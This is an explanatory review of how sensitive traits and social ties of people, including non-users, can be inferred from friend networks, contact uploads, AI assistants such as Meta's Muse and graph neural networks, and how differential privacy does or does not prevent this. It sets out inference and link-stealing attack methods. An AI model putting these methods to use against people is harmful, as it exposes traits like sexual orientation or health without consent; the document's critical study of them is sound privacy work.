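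The program learned from the people who were members at that point, using only information about the people around each member. The researchers then assumed that 50%, 70% or 90% of members had shared their contacts, deleted the other members' ties to non-users, and applied the program to every non-user who still had at least one tie. They repeated this ten times for each percentage.

The privacy leak factor now measures how much kappa, the measure of success beyond chance, rises as the share of people who have joined goes from 0% to 100%.

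| Class | 50% of members share contacts | 70% share | 90% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight men | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Straight women | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Bisexual women | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Bisexual men | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Gay men | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Lesbian women | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| All classes | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.16 |

Sarigol and colleagues found that non-users became more predictable as the network grew, except for lesbian women, for whom there was no significant effect. The slopes for straight women were borderline at the two higher levels of sharing. At the highest level, growth from 10% to 90% of eventual users would add about 0.13 to the average kappa.

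Gay men had the steepest slope in the test on members, at 0.24, but one of the flattest in the test on non-users. The two slopes measure different things, because the first test varied how many members stated their orientation and the second varied how many people had joined. Gay men who join but don't state their orientation thus seem to lose more privacy when other members state theirs than gay men who never joined lose when the service grows.

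When 60% of people had joined the service and 90% of members shared their contacts, the program correctly classified about 52% of non-users with at least one friend who was a member. In the test on members, 47% of people were straight men. If the mix was similar among non-users, labeling them all straight men would have been right nearly as often. Techlicious reported 60% accuracy for non-members against about 5% for random guessing, which makes the method seem much stronger than these results do.

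Non-users whose friends had many friends of their own were easier to classify. For gay men, the friends' orientation also mattered. When about a tenth of a gay non-user's friends on the service were gay, the program identified him 9% of the time, and the rate rose clearly when the share was between 20% and 50%.

In *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, Garcia (2017) returned to Friendster and predicted relationship status as well as sexual orientation, this time directly from friends' answers, without a trained model. The predictions improved as the network grew and as more users shared their contacts, and each effect strengthened the other. The formula above may explain this. A company sees a non-user's tie to a friend only if that friend has joined and uploaded an address book, so the number of visible ties depends on the product $a\rho$. Doubling the share of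 members who upload therefore adds far more ties when most people have joined than when few have.

Garcia used only the most basic public information so as not to give anyone a tool for profiling people, according to Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice*. A company with messages, photos and locations would have much more data to draw on.

### Where future Twitter users lived

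Garcia, Goel and colleagues tested the idea on Twitter, which, unlike Friendster, was still active. They generated random account numbers and kept 1,017 English-language accounts, excluding celebrities, spammers and anyone with fewer than 50 friends or followers. They defined a friend as anyone an account holder had mentioned at least four times in tweets, and found 68,447 friends.

For each of the 1,017 people, the researchers looked only at friends who had joined Twitter earlier and had shared their contacts. They assumed that anyone who had posted at least once from Twitter's iPhone or Android app had shared their contacts, though a person can use an app without letting it read the address book. More than 78% of the users in the data had posted from one of these apps. The researchers guessed that each person lived in the most common city among those friends, and could check the guess for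 the 630 people whose own location they knew.

Half the program's guesses about where people lived were within 68.7 km of the right place, and 32% named the right city. When it used random Twitter users instead of friends, the median error was 6,308.9 km and it almost never named the right city. That baseline is easy to beat because the random users came from all over the world, while most people's friends lived in their own country. A better comparison is with methods that use full information about existing members, which typically have errors between 28.3 and 57.2 km. The program located people who hadn't yet joined nearly as accurately as those methods locate members.

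People with more friends on the service were easier to locate. In the fitted trend, doubling the number of earlier friends who shared their contacts reduced the location error by about 29%, although individual results varied widely.

The researchers also tried to predict what people would write in their Twitter biographies. They converted each biography into two numbers that summarised its wording and guessed a person's numbers by averaging those of their friends. Overall, the guesses were no better than chance, and they beat chance only for people with an above-average number of friends already on Twitter. The study provides good evidence about location, but almost none about health, politics or sexuality, because the two numbers don't correspond to any particular trait.

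### Later joiners as stand-ins for non-users

Researchers can't check a guess about someone who has no profile, so they test their guesses on people who joined later and wrote one. The drawback is that the test leaves out people who never join.

People who join a service probably had more friends on it beforehand than people who never join, because friends invite one another. On Twitter, people with more friends there were easier to locate. If that also holds outside the sample, the method works less well on people who never join than the published figures suggest. The Twitter study also excluded people with few friends or followers, which makes its figures more optimistic still.

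Another weakness is that Garcia and colleagues identified each person's friends from that person's own tweets, which did not exist until the person joined. Some of these friends may be people they met on Twitter. Those ties could not have been in anyone's address book before the person joined, so a company guessing at that time would have had fewer ties to use.

Real address books may also contain information that the studies lacked, including home addresses, workplaces and ties to people who would never become friends online. The researchers suggest a better test, combining a service's contact data with facts that real non-users volunteered. This would need a company's cooperation.

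### What Facebook has held and said

Garcia and colleagues report finding no evidence that any company had built profiles of non-users. Most of what is known about actual practice concerns Facebook, and the evidence is much stronger for storing contact details than for inferring traits.

In 2011 the advocacy group Europe-vs-Facebook complained that Facebook was gathering data on people without accounts. According to Greenemeier's *Social Media Sites Can Profile Your Contacts*, the complaint covered their names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses.

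Two years later a bug revealed some of what Facebook stored. Users could download a copy of their own data, and some of these files included email addresses or phone numbers that the user's contacts had never given the user. The details came from address books that other people had uploaded. If Luis knew only Nadia's work email, his file might also contain her mobile number because one of her friends had uploaded it. The bug exposed details of about 6 million users. Garcia notes in the lecture slides *Complex Privacy in Online Social Networks* that some users found mobile numbers in the data the company held about them.

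The bug is good evidence that Facebook combined contact details from different people's address books and attached them to individual accounts. The result was a partial shadow profile, containing recorded details rather than inferred traits. Facebook said the downloads also included addresses and numbers that weren't linked to any account or name. Some of these probably belonged to people who had never joined, and others may have been users' old or second addresses.

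According to Techlicious, Facebook has said that it does not maintain "shadow accounts or profiles" on people without accounts. In April 2018, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told a US House committee that the company did collect data on people who had not signed up, for security purposes. These statements are compatible because a company can store data about non-users without organising it into a profile of each person. But neither lets outsiders check what the company does with the data.

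Friend suggestions are the most visible use of uploaded contacts. In 2016 the journalist Kashmir Hill described a psychiatrist whose patients had appeared in one another's suggestions on Facebook. The psychiatrist had given Facebook a phone number but hadn't shared any contacts. One possible explanation is that the patients had all saved the number and uploaded their address books, but nobody outside the company confirmed this. Although a suggestion is only a guess about who knows whom, it could still reveal health information to these patients, because a stranger on the list was likely to be seeing the same psychiatrist.

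Facebook can also collect a non-user's browsing history. Many websites contain the Facebook Pixel, a piece of code that reports visitors' actions to the company. Facebook can recognise a returning browser by a cookie, a small file stored in the browser, without knowing whose browser it is. When someone follows a link from Facebook to another site, Facebook adds a one-time tag to the address, and this tag can connect the browser to an account. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Facebook Web Tracking* (Bekos and Kourtellis, 2022) showed that under some conditions Facebook could match a new user's earlier anonymous browsing to their account, going back as far as 2015. The paper did not show that Facebook does this.

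### Assistants that read messages

An address book contains little more than names and contact details. Email and chat messages also contain what people say about each other. Personal AI assistants, such as Muse, which Meta released in September 2026, can now read these messages on a user's behalf.

TIME's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) analysed the assistant's internal instructions, which users can open through its file browser. The instructions direct Muse to update the pages it keeps on the user and on people who appear in the chats, messages and emails it has read every hour. These pages cover contacts who do not use Muse, and record how the user met each contact, what interests they share, what they have argued about, and "tensions and alliances" within the group. Muse had 4 million users when the article appeared on 6 October.

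A Meta spokesperson did not dispute the findings. The company said that Muse remembers what matters to users, "including information about others that you choose to share", and that they can tell it to forget particular things. It also told TIME that it does not share the data with its advertising system or with other people's Muse agents. The agents do contribute lessons for improving the product, after removing names and other identifying details. When TIME reported, Meta planned to offer encryption later in 2026 that would prevent even the company from reading the data.

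Meta's reply covers the user's control but not the contact's. If Luis uses Muse, he can tell it to forget something about Ruth, but Ruth may not know the page exists.

If, as Meta says, the pages stay separate, no single Muse agent has a full picture of Ruth. Ten friends who use Muse would have ten pages about her, each based on one friend's messages. Combining them would produce a far more detailed shadow profile than any set of uploaded address books could, but TIME found no evidence that Meta does this. The article mainly describes what Muse is instructed to record, which may differ from what the pages contain.

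TIME reports that Muse tries to infer goals its users have not stated, but does not report that it infers sensitive traits such as a contact's health or sexual orientation. Muse might not have to infer them, because a message can reveal them directly, as when a friend writes to Luis that Ruth is starting chemotherapy.

### Guesses from a phone's contacts

Language models can also infer traits from the contacts and calendar on a phone. Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* with an app called Priva-See. The 465 participants, all adults in the United States, gave the app access to their contacts, location, calendar and photos, and iPhone users also shared their reminders. The app uploaded up to 5,000 contacts but only 10 photos per person. Two of Meta's openly available Llama models then guessed at sensitive subjects,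 and a further step selected the five guesses for each person that seemed most likely to be sensitive, specific and accurate. On a five-point scale, participants rated 48.8% of these guesses completely accurate, 16.7% partly accurate, 3.6% in the middle, 13.1% somewhat inaccurate and 17.8% extremely inaccurate.

Nearly a third of the guesses were wrong to some degree, even after the selection step. The ratings are also hard to compare with accuracy figures from other studies, because many of the guesses would be true of most people. One example described a suburban homeowner with a moderate to high income and probably dependants.

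The models received each contact's name, area code and organisation. Radway and colleagues found that people often use the organisation field to note how they know someone, so a person might save a date under "Tinder". In one case the model guessed that a participant was a member of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints because organisation names among the contacts included a term common in that church. This is the same reasoning as a neighbour vote, except that the model used organisation names instead of the contacts' own statements about their religion. Participants rated 53.9% of guesses as accurate when the model's explanation mentioned contacts, and 62.3% when it mentioned area codes. But a model's explanation may not reflect what produced the guess.

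Many of the guesses could have been about someone other than the phone's owner. Radway and colleagues classed 23.9% as about "the user or someone close to them", 9.6% as about a family member or relationship, and 2.2% as about a child. Some guesses were counted in more than one category. One guess was that the participant or someone close to them had a child with a genetic condition. Another was of a possible pregnancy, based on a calendar entry that combined a name with the word "ultrasound".

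A guess worded as "you or someone close to you," for example, is easier to get right because it can be true of any of several people. The ratings also came from the phone's owner, who may not know whether a friend has the condition. The study therefore shows how often such guesses seemed right to the owner, but it includes no separate accuracy rate for predictions about friends and relatives.

Radway and colleagues designed Priva-See to resemble what they think advertising companies could build. They regard its accuracy as a lower bound on what companies could achieve, because companies have more data and computing power. That is plausible, but participants had to share at least 30 contacts and 10 photos, and about half of the eligible people recruited did not go ahead. An ordinary app would often get less access. The researchers deleted the raw data and the guesses after each session. A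 commercial app might keep both, and Google relies on developers to describe truthfully what happens to data once it leaves an Android phone.

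## How far can the reported accuracy be trusted for people who stay silent?

Inference most harms the privacy of people who keep a trait to themselves, but nearly all the accuracy figures come from people who had stated theirs, so they may not hold for silent people. Researchers often test on groups in which the trait is much more common than in the population. People who conceal a trait may also have different friends from people who announce it, and a pattern a model learned in one network may be weak or absent in another.

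### Rare traits

Suppose a researcher tests a classifier on 1,000 people who have a trait and 1,000 who don't. It flags 800 of the first group and 100 of the second. Recall is 80%, the false positive rate (the share of people without the trait whom it flags) is 10%, and precision is 800 out of 900, or 89%. Someone then runs the same classifier on 10,000 people, 3% of whom have the trait. With the same recall and false positive rate, it flags 240 of the 300 who have it and 970 of the 9,700 who don't. Precision falls to 240 out of 1,210, or about 20%.

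Odds are a quick way to convert one figure into the other. This classifier flags people with the trait eight times as often as people without it, so a flag multiplies the odds that someone has the trait by eight. In the balanced test, the odds rise from 1:1 to 8:1. At a base rate of 3%, they rise from 3:97 to about 1:4, which is close to the result for the woman whose friends raised her estimate from 3% to 23%.

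Gelman, Mattson and Simpson made this argument about guessing sexual orientation from faces in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement* (2018). In one experiment they criticise, students judged 400 photographs, half of them of gay people, and were right 60% of the time. In another, Wang and Kosinski trained a program on 35,326 dating-site photographs, about half of them from people seeking a same-sex partner. It correctly classified 70% to 80% of the photographs held back for testing. Gelman and colleagues calculate that if 4% of people are gay, a classifier that correctly identifies 90% of gay people and 90% of straight people would be wrong about nearly three quarters of those it flagged as gay. Separately, in *Gayface Data Replicability Problems* (2024), Gelman wrote that results from the data shared for Wang and Kosinski's study seemed to differ from the published ones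 by more than the accompanying note suggested.

The base-rate argument applies equally to friend lists, because the calculation doesn't depend on the kind of evidence behind the flag. A flag is right more often than wrong only if

$$f<\frac{p\,r}{1-p}$$

where $f$ is the false positive rate, $p$ is the base rate and $r$ is recall. With a base rate of 3% and recall of 80%, the false positive rate has to be below 2.5%. Even a classifier that found every person with the trait would need a rate of about 3% or less. This problem is most serious for sexual orientation and for particular illnesses. It matters less for telling American Democrats from Republicans, since the two groups are similar in size.

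### The people with the highest scores

A classifier with low overall precision can still expose some people, because whoever runs it can act on the highest scores alone. Suppose a stricter cut-off catches only 10% of people with the trait but flags just 0.1% of the others. Among the same 10,000 people, it misses 270 who have the trait, but it flags 30 correctly and only about 10 wrongly, a precision of 75%. The Friendster model similarly reached 60% precision for lesbian women while finding almost none of them.

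*Your most telling friends* (2021), which estimated Twitter users' ideology starting from the accounts of French members of parliament, found the same trade-off, since the number of users it could place depended on how much error the researchers accepted. Gelman and colleagues also accept that partial classification is possible, and recommend an "unsure" group for people near the borderline.

Precision among the highest-scoring people still has to be measured, because a high score can rest on almost no evidence. A simple neighbour vote, for example, scores anyone whose only labelled friend has the trait at 100%.

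How much error is acceptable depends on the use. For an advertiser, a precision of 20% is more than six times better than showing adverts at random, and a wasted advert costs little. In *Node Attribute Prediction on Multilayer Networks with Weighted and Directed Edges*, Zhang, Altenburger and colleagues (2023), most of whom worked at Meta, used the comments that linked more than 100 million Facebook users to predict who would click on retail adverts. They write that such predictions have become "commonplace across organizations with rich social network data". This is evidence that companies make predictions from social ties, but clicking on an advert is not a sensitive trait.

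A court deciding about one person could not rely on a flag that is wrong four times out of five, but a government that persecutes gay people might find it useful. The flag would cut the number of people to investigate from 10,000 to 1,210 and still include 240 of the 300 gay people among them.

### People who disclose and people who conceal

Researchers can check a guess only when they have the true answer, so they mostly test on people who disclosed the trait. Someone who hides a trait may also avoid friends who are open about it, or leave them off a public friend list. In the earlier invented example, 20% of the friends of people with the trait had it too, compared with 3% of everyone else's friends. A program that flagged anyone with the trait among at least two of their ten friends would catch about 62% of people with the trait and 3.5% of the others. For people who hide the trait, if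 only 6% of their friends have it, the program would catch about 12%.

Precision would also fall. If 3% of silent people have the trait and their friendships are like those of people who disclose it, about 36% of the silent people flagged would have it. With the weaker pattern, only about 10% would. A test on people who had disclosed the trait would not reveal this drop.

The bias could also be in the opposite direction. People with a trait that is dangerous to admit may say nothing about it online but rely heavily on friends who share it. Stigma may also make the trait more common among silent people than among those who fill in their profiles. If so, a base rate taken from profiles would be too low.

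The best evidence of how much the choice of test subjects matters comes from research on political views. In *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, Cohen and Ruths (2013) tested a classifier based on one that Ruths had developed with Al Zamal and Liu. This version used each person's own tweets and simple account statistics, but not their neighbours' tweets. The last column shows how often always guessing the larger party would be right.

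| American Twitter users | Number | Accuracy | Constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians | 397 | 91% | 51% |
| People who state their politics on their profile | 1,837 | 84% | 53% |
| People who discuss politics without stating a side | 262 | 68% | 60% |

Accuracy was 23 percentage points lower for ordinary users than for politicians, and its advantage over always guessing the same party fell from 40 points to eight. The topics associated with Republicans and Democrats overlapped by 61% among ordinary users, compared with 37% among politicians. Classifiers trained on one group and tested on another were right between 54% and 72% of the time.

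Even the 68% wasn't measured on people who are silent about politics. Cohen and Ruths started with 10,000 users and looked for tweets with political hashtags that neither party favoured. Paid workers read up to ten such tweets per user, and the researchers kept a user only if at least three of five workers agreed on the party, which left about 3% of the original users. The rest included people who never mentioned politics, and the researchers couldn't test the classifier on them because nobody could label them.

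Cohen and Ruths suggested that the behaviour of a user's neighbours might help classify ordinary users. *Inferring User Political Preferences from Streaming Communications* (Volkova, Coppersmith and Van Durme, 2014) compared predictions from a person's own tweets with predictions from their neighbours' tweets, for three groups that each had about equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

| How the researchers chose the users | Number | Own tweets | Neighbours' tweets |
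|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt from the dataset of Al Zamal and colleagues | 371 | 89% | 92% |
| Followed one party's 2012 presidential ticket | 1,031 | 72% | 75% |
| Less politically active, with a party named in their biography | 270 | 57% | 67% |

For the first group, the paper's text gives a lower figure for neighbours, 86%. Neighbours helped most in the third group, where people's own tweets were least informative. But the 67% came from the tweets of people the user had mentioned, and the tweets of people the user had retweeted gave 64%. Someone who never posts has mentioned and retweeted nobody, so the only neighbours left are the accounts they follow and their followers. Everyone in the third group had also publicly named a party, so the result is weak evidence about people who keep their politics private.

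More recent work has a similar gap. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) labels Reddit users Republican or Democrat if their contributions to a forum for that side had a positive average score. Five of the researchers checked these labels by reading 50 comments from each user they classified. The check supports the labels for people who comment in partisan forums, but it can't cover people who only read them. In *Beyond Binary Labels*, Preoţiuc-Pietro, Liu and colleagues (2017) wrote that predicting politics from posts had worked only for telling apart publicly declared liberals and conservatives. Their study used a seven-point scale, and most of its predictions missed the user's exact position.

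Asking people in confidence is the obvious way to test guesses about what they withhold. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025) used surveys to study opinions that members of online communities don't voice. For Reddit's r/politics, it compared the political affiliations reported by 218 active members with the slant of 29,589 links posted there. This compares a community with its content, so it doesn't test guesses about individuals. Radway and colleagues came closer by having phone owners rate guesses about themselves, but many of those guesses did not rely on contacts. For guesses about sexual orientation based on friends, the closest thing to a confidential test is still the private check of ten men at MIT.

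### From one network to another

A model can also fail when it is trained on one set of people and applied to another. Altenburger and Ugander (2021), in *Which Node Attribute Prediction Task Are We Solving?*, tested this with gender in the Facebook networks of American colleges. LINK might learn that Frank's friends are mostly women, but that doesn't help at a college where nobody knows Frank. Counting a student's female friends doesn't work either if nobody at the new college has disclosed their gender.

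When a model is applied to a network of different people, it can use only features that have the same meaning in both networks, such as how many friends a person has and whether those friends know one another. Altenburger and Ugander trained a model on such features at Amherst College, and it predicted gender poorly at other colleges. LINK did better when the people stayed the same and only the kind of tie changed. Altenburger and Ugander trained it on Facebook friendships among 800 students in Copenhagen, then applied it to the students' text messages, phone calls and physical proximity recorded by Bluetooth.

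The same difficulty can arise within a single network if few people disclose the trait. Altenburger and Ugander cite a phone network of 1.5 million people in which researchers had labels for 856, so very few of the others had a labelled contact.

Even where labels are available, the strength of homophily may differ. Suppose a model learned from a network in which 20% of the friends of people with a trait share it, and it gives someone with three trait-holders among ten friends a 70% chance of having the trait. In a network where that share is 10%, the chance for someone with the same friend list should be only about 40%, but the model would still give 70%. *Towards Quantifying Sampling Bias in Network Inference* (2018) describes earlier work in which models that used ties generally beat models that used only people's own data, but did slightly worse when homophily was very low.

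Homophily can also change over time. Gelman and colleagues point out that the signals gay people send have changed along with their place in the culture. Friend lists may have changed too. More people now state their orientation, which gives a program more labels, but gay people may also mix more freely with straight people, which would weaken homophily. The friendship data from MIT and Friendster are too old to show which effect is larger.

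Another source of error is treating every online tie as a friendship. Fu and colleagues found that Weibo users who followed each other were nearly twice as likely to share a university as pairs in which only one followed the other. The difference nearly disappeared for broad occupational groups. Zhang and colleagues found little overlap between the Facebook and Instagram ties of American adults who had linked their accounts, so accuracy measured on Facebook friends is a poor guide to what Instagram follows reveal. Direct ties may not be the best evidence either. *Your most telling friends* found that people with ties similar to a user's were a better guide to that user's ideology than the user's direct connections.

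People who don't use a service can also differ from those who do. *Quantifying discrepancies in opinion spectra from online and offline networks* (2016) found that the political spectrum of Twitter users differed significantly from that of the offline public, and that partisanship was widespread among the users. A model trained on Twitter users may therefore overestimate how partisan a non-user is.

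### Who bears the errors

Friend-based inference is more likely to mislabel some people than others. If a program flags anyone with at least two gay friends out of ten, every straight person it wrongly flags has at least two gay friends. A woman who volunteers at an HIV charity is more likely to be mislabelled than someone who avoids people with HIV. This gives people a reason to avoid a stigmatised group, much as borrowers in the model by Wei and colleagues dropped their poorer friends.

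People whom a program misses are affected differently. Someone hiding a trait from a hostile government benefits when the program overlooks them, but misses out on help if a health service uses the program to decide whom to offer it to.

A wrong label is also hard to discover and harder to disprove. Under Meta's settlement, a user the system wrongly places under 13 can recover the account by proving their age, but no document proves that a man is straight or that a woman has never had depression. Where the law punishes homosexuality, a straight man the police wrongly flag may face the same search and interrogation as a gay man.

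The accuracy studies count wrong guesses but don't track what happens to the people guessed about. Policing provides a documented case, though the label was a predicted risk of violence and not one of the traits discussed here. In 2013 Chicago police had a list of about 400 people whom they considered most likely to shoot someone or be shot, based partly on who had been arrested with whom. A police commander visited a 22-year-old man on the list to warn him, although he had no record of violence. He was on the list partly because a childhood friend, with whom he had once been arrested over marijuana, had been shot dead. A 2016 evaluation by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found that people on the list were about as likely as similar people to become victims of a shooting, but that police were more likely to arrest them for a shooting.

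## Does differential privacy stop inference from neighbours?

A company that holds a friendship graph may publish a version of it for researchers, or let customers query a model trained on it. Both can expose the people in the graph, even if the company removes their names and sensitive traits. Differential privacy is the main mathematical protection against such leaks. It adds random noise so that the output depends very little on any one tie or person. With enough noise, outsiders can't tell who is friends with whom. But they can still learn that friends tend to share a trait, and use this to infer the trait of anyone whose friends they know.

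### Ties that a model gives away

A graph neural network combines each person's data with their friends' data (message passing), so it often makes similar predictions for two people who are friends. An outsider who sees only the predictions can use this similarity to guess who is connected. In *Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks* (2020), He, Jia and colleagues tested eight versions of this attack, which differed in what the attacker already knew, on eight datasets. In several cases the AUC was above 0.95. Even with an AUC this high, many of the top-ranked pairs can be false ties, as happened when Horvát and colleagues tried to recover ties between non-members.

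*Link Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2024) extended the attack to models that can make predictions for people outside the training graph. The predictions alone revealed ties, including "surprising" ones that ordinary methods of predicting friendships miss. These methods look for people with similar profiles or friends in common, so they tend to overlook ties between very different people with separate social circles, who may have good reason to keep those ties private.

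Social ties can also leak from data that contain no friend list. *When Behavioral Data Betray Users* (Shi, 2026) proposes a framework for diagnosing and preventing leaks of social interactions from behavioural data.

### Traits in a published graph

Removing a sensitive trait from a graph before publishing it leaves the ties and the rest of each profile in place. In *Taipan*, Song and Palanisamy (2026) tested what an attacker could recover from the remaining data. The attacker also has a second graph, perhaps from a data breach or a research archive, that still includes the traits. The attacker trains a model on the second graph, adapts it to the published one, and infers several traits at once. The owner has no chance to notice because the attacker never queries the owner's systems.

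Two of the four test graphs came from Pokec, a Slovak social network, and each covered about 67,000 users in a different province. The traits were age, gender and region. The other two were credit datasets, whose edges join customers with similar accounts or payments, whether or not they know each other. None of the tests covered health, sexual orientation or political views.

When the attacker trained on one graph and attacked another from the same Pokec province, the average AUC was as high as 0.80. It fell to 0.64–0.66 when the attacker trained on one province and attacked the other. Training on one credit dataset and attacking the other gave an AUC of 0.51–0.54, close to chance. The 0.80 is therefore a best case, in which the attacker already has labelled data on people very similar to the targets.

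*Does Black-box Attribute Inference Attacks on Graph Neural Networks Constitute Privacy Risk?* (Olatunji, Hizber and colleagues, 2023) examined whether access to a trained model helps an attacker who already has much of the data. In each test, the attacker tried to recover hidden traits for 100 people. One approach filled in each missing value from the person's neighbours, much as label propagation does, without using the model. Another also queried the model and kept the values that made its predictions most confident.

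For yes-or-no traits, the attacks without the model did up to 4% better when the attacker knew nobody's sensitive values. When the attacker already knew half of them, the model helped in some cases, with the largest gain, 21%, on a network of scientific papers. Olatunji and colleagues conclude that attackers generally learn little more from the models than from ordinary methods of estimating missing values. This is less reassuring for the people in the graph than it is about the models, because estimating a missing value from neighbours is itself the inference they may fear.

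### The definition

Four computer scientists, Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith, laid the basis for differential privacy in 2006. In its common form, a program $M$ is differentially private if

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

for every set of possible outputs $S$ and every two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record. The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and smaller values give stronger protection. The number $\delta$ (delta) is a small allowance for failure, which researchers usually set below one divided by the number of records.

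If we ignore delta, an epsilon of 1 means that no output can be more than $e$, or about 2.7, times as likely with a record as without it. Suppose an attacker knows everyone else's data and thinks there is a 3% chance that a woman has some trait. If the program protects each person's trait at an epsilon of 1, its output can raise that estimate to at most about 8%. At an epsilon of 4, an output can be up to about 55 times as likely, and at 8 nearly 3,000 times, which could make the attacker almost certain.

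Two other properties matter for graphs. Privacy budgets add up, so two releases from the same data, each with an epsilon of 1, use a total budget of 2. Later processing of a private output can't weaken the guarantee unless it uses the original data again.

### Hiding a tie or hiding a person

The definition depends on what counts as one record. The two datasets differ by a single tie under edge-level privacy, and by one person, along with all their ties and other data, under node-level privacy. *Node Differential Privacy via Node-Stable Graph Projections* (2026) gives an email thread as an example of what edge-level privacy hides. Node-level privacy would hide everything the person had ever sent or received.

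Suppose a company publishes, for every user, the number of friends who have a trait. If it removes the tie between Ana and Ben, Ana's count falls by 1 if Ben has the trait, and Ben's falls by 1 if Ana has it. The published numbers therefore change by at most 2 in total. If Ana's trait changes, the count of every friend she has changes by 1. With a limit of 100 friends per person, the total change can be 100. If the company removes Ana, her own count can also drop from 100 to 0, so the total change can be 200.

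A standard method adds noise drawn from the Laplace distribution, so the noise is most likely to be near zero and equally likely to be positive or negative. Beigi and Liu explain that the scale of the noise is the largest possible total change divided by epsilon.

| What the noise hides | Largest total change | Noise scale at an epsilon of 1 | Half of the counts are off by less than | 95% are off by less than |
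|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tie | 2 | 2 | 1.4 | 6 |
| One person's trait | 100 | 100 | 69 | 300 |
| One person and all their ties | 200 | 200 | 139 | 599 |

Noise with a scale of 2 would hide every individual tie and keep the counts useful, but it would also leave the trait easy to guess. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that 20% of the friends of people with the trait have it too, compared with 3% of other people's friends. Among users with 100 friends, those with the trait would have about 20 friends who share it, and the others would have about three friends with it. Noise that is usually smaller than 6 will seldom make one group look like the other.

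Noise with a scale of 100 makes a count between 0 and 100 almost meaningless. The difference between 20 and 3 would change the odds for the user by at most 19%, which would raise an estimate of 3% to about 3.5%. The company can still publish accurate figures about large groups. The average count across 10,000 users changes by at most 0.01 when one person's trait changes, so noise with a scale of 0.01 is enough.

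The limit of 100 friends also needs care. In a sparse graph, where most people have few ties, one very popular person can account for a large share of all the data, so a program usually has to shorten long friend lists before counting. But removing one person can free a place on each friend's shortened list, and ties that the program had dropped can then come back, changing other people's lists. *Node Differential Privacy via Node-Stable Graph Projections* presents a way of shortening lists that keeps this knock-on effect small and matches the accuracy possible when everyone is known in advance to have few ties.

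### Publishing a whole graph

Publishing a complete graph with node-level privacy is harder than publishing a few counts. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for releasing graphs, describes PrivCom, which keeps every person in the published graph and has to add many false ties to make people indistinguishable.

Song and Palanisamy also tested their attack against PrivDPR, which produces an artificial graph with node-level privacy. The first column of results gives the range without this protection across the three kinds of graph neural network they tried.

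| Graph | Average AUC without noise | Epsilon of 10 | Epsilon of 1 | Epsilon of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec, one province | 0.77 to 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Pokec, the other province | 0.71 to 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| German credit data | 0.67 to 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Credit card data | 0.60 to 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

PrivDPR protected the credit card data, where the attack's AUC of 0.51 was barely better than chance. Song and Palanisamy conclude that PrivDPR does not defend effectively against the attack, citing an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 79.5% on this data at an epsilon of 0.1. But most people in the dataset share the same value for at least one of the traits, and guessing at random from the overall frequencies already scored 72%.

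Differential privacy did not stop the inference on Pokec. Making epsilon a hundred times smaller hardly changed the result, which suggests that much of the remaining evidence did not come from the ties. Song and Palanisamy note that PrivDPR doesn't explicitly remove traces of the sensitive traits from people's other features, of which each Pokec profile has more than 260. If a company publishes those features unaltered, the release as a whole lacks node-level privacy, however much noise the company adds to the ties.

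### Training a private graph neural network

A company can also add the noise while it trains a model. Ordinary private training methods limit how much each person can affect the model, but in a graph one person's data affect the predictions for their friends, and for friends of friends after two rounds of message passing. The trained model uses the graph whenever it makes a prediction, so protecting the training alone is not enough.

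*GAP* (Sajadmanesh, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2022) deals with this by using the ties in only one stage. It first trains a small network on each person's own data, without any ties, and uses it to compress those data into 16 numbers. It scales each person's numbers so that everyone has the same weight, then adds up the numbers of each person's friends, adds random noise to every sum, and scales the results again. It can repeat the summing, noise and scaling to reach friends of friends and beyond, up to five steps away. It then stores the noisy sums and trains a second network on them. Because neither training nor prediction uses the ties again, hundreds of rounds of training cause no more privacy loss than one.

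For edge-level privacy, the cost is

$$\varepsilon=\frac{K}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{\sqrt{2K\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sigma}$$

where $K$ is the number of steps and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. With two steps, an epsilon of 4 and a delta of one in ten million, $\sigma$ is about 2.1. Across 16 numbers, that gives noise with a typical total length of about 8.5, while each friend adds a list of length 1. If someone has 62 friends with similar data, the sum can be several times larger than the noise. If someone has three friends, the noise swamps it. Sajadmanesh and colleagues accordingly warn that the method does worse on graphs where people have few ties.

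Only one of the three test datasets describes people. It contains the Facebook friendships of students at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign in 2005, and the task was to guess each student's class year. The nodes in the other two are Reddit posts and Amazon products.

| Data | Accuracy without ties | With ties and edge-level noise (epsilon of 4) | With ties and no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
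| Facebook students | 50.8% | 76.3% | 80.0% |
| Reddit posts | 82.4% | 98.7% | 99.4% |
| Amazon products | 71.1% | 83.8% | 91.2% |

For the students, ties raised accuracy by 29 percentage points without noise and by 25.5 points with it, so the private model kept about 87% of the gain. The researchers rightly count this as a success, because they wanted to hide ties without spoiling the predictions. However, edge-level privacy did very little to prevent inference about a student who had withheld the information. Sajadmanesh and colleagues say that edge-level privacy suits only cases where people's own data are public or not sensitive.

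Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Privacy Framework with Contractive GNN Layers for Multi-hop Aggregations*, reduced the privacy loss from taking more steps. In the usual accounting, each step adds the same amount to the privacy loss, so ten steps need far more noise than one. Their method, CARIBOU, shrinks the differences between people's numbers at each step and reveals only the final result, so the effect of any one tie fades. If each step halves the differences, the privacy loss from the steps never exceeds that of three ordinary steps, however many the model takes.

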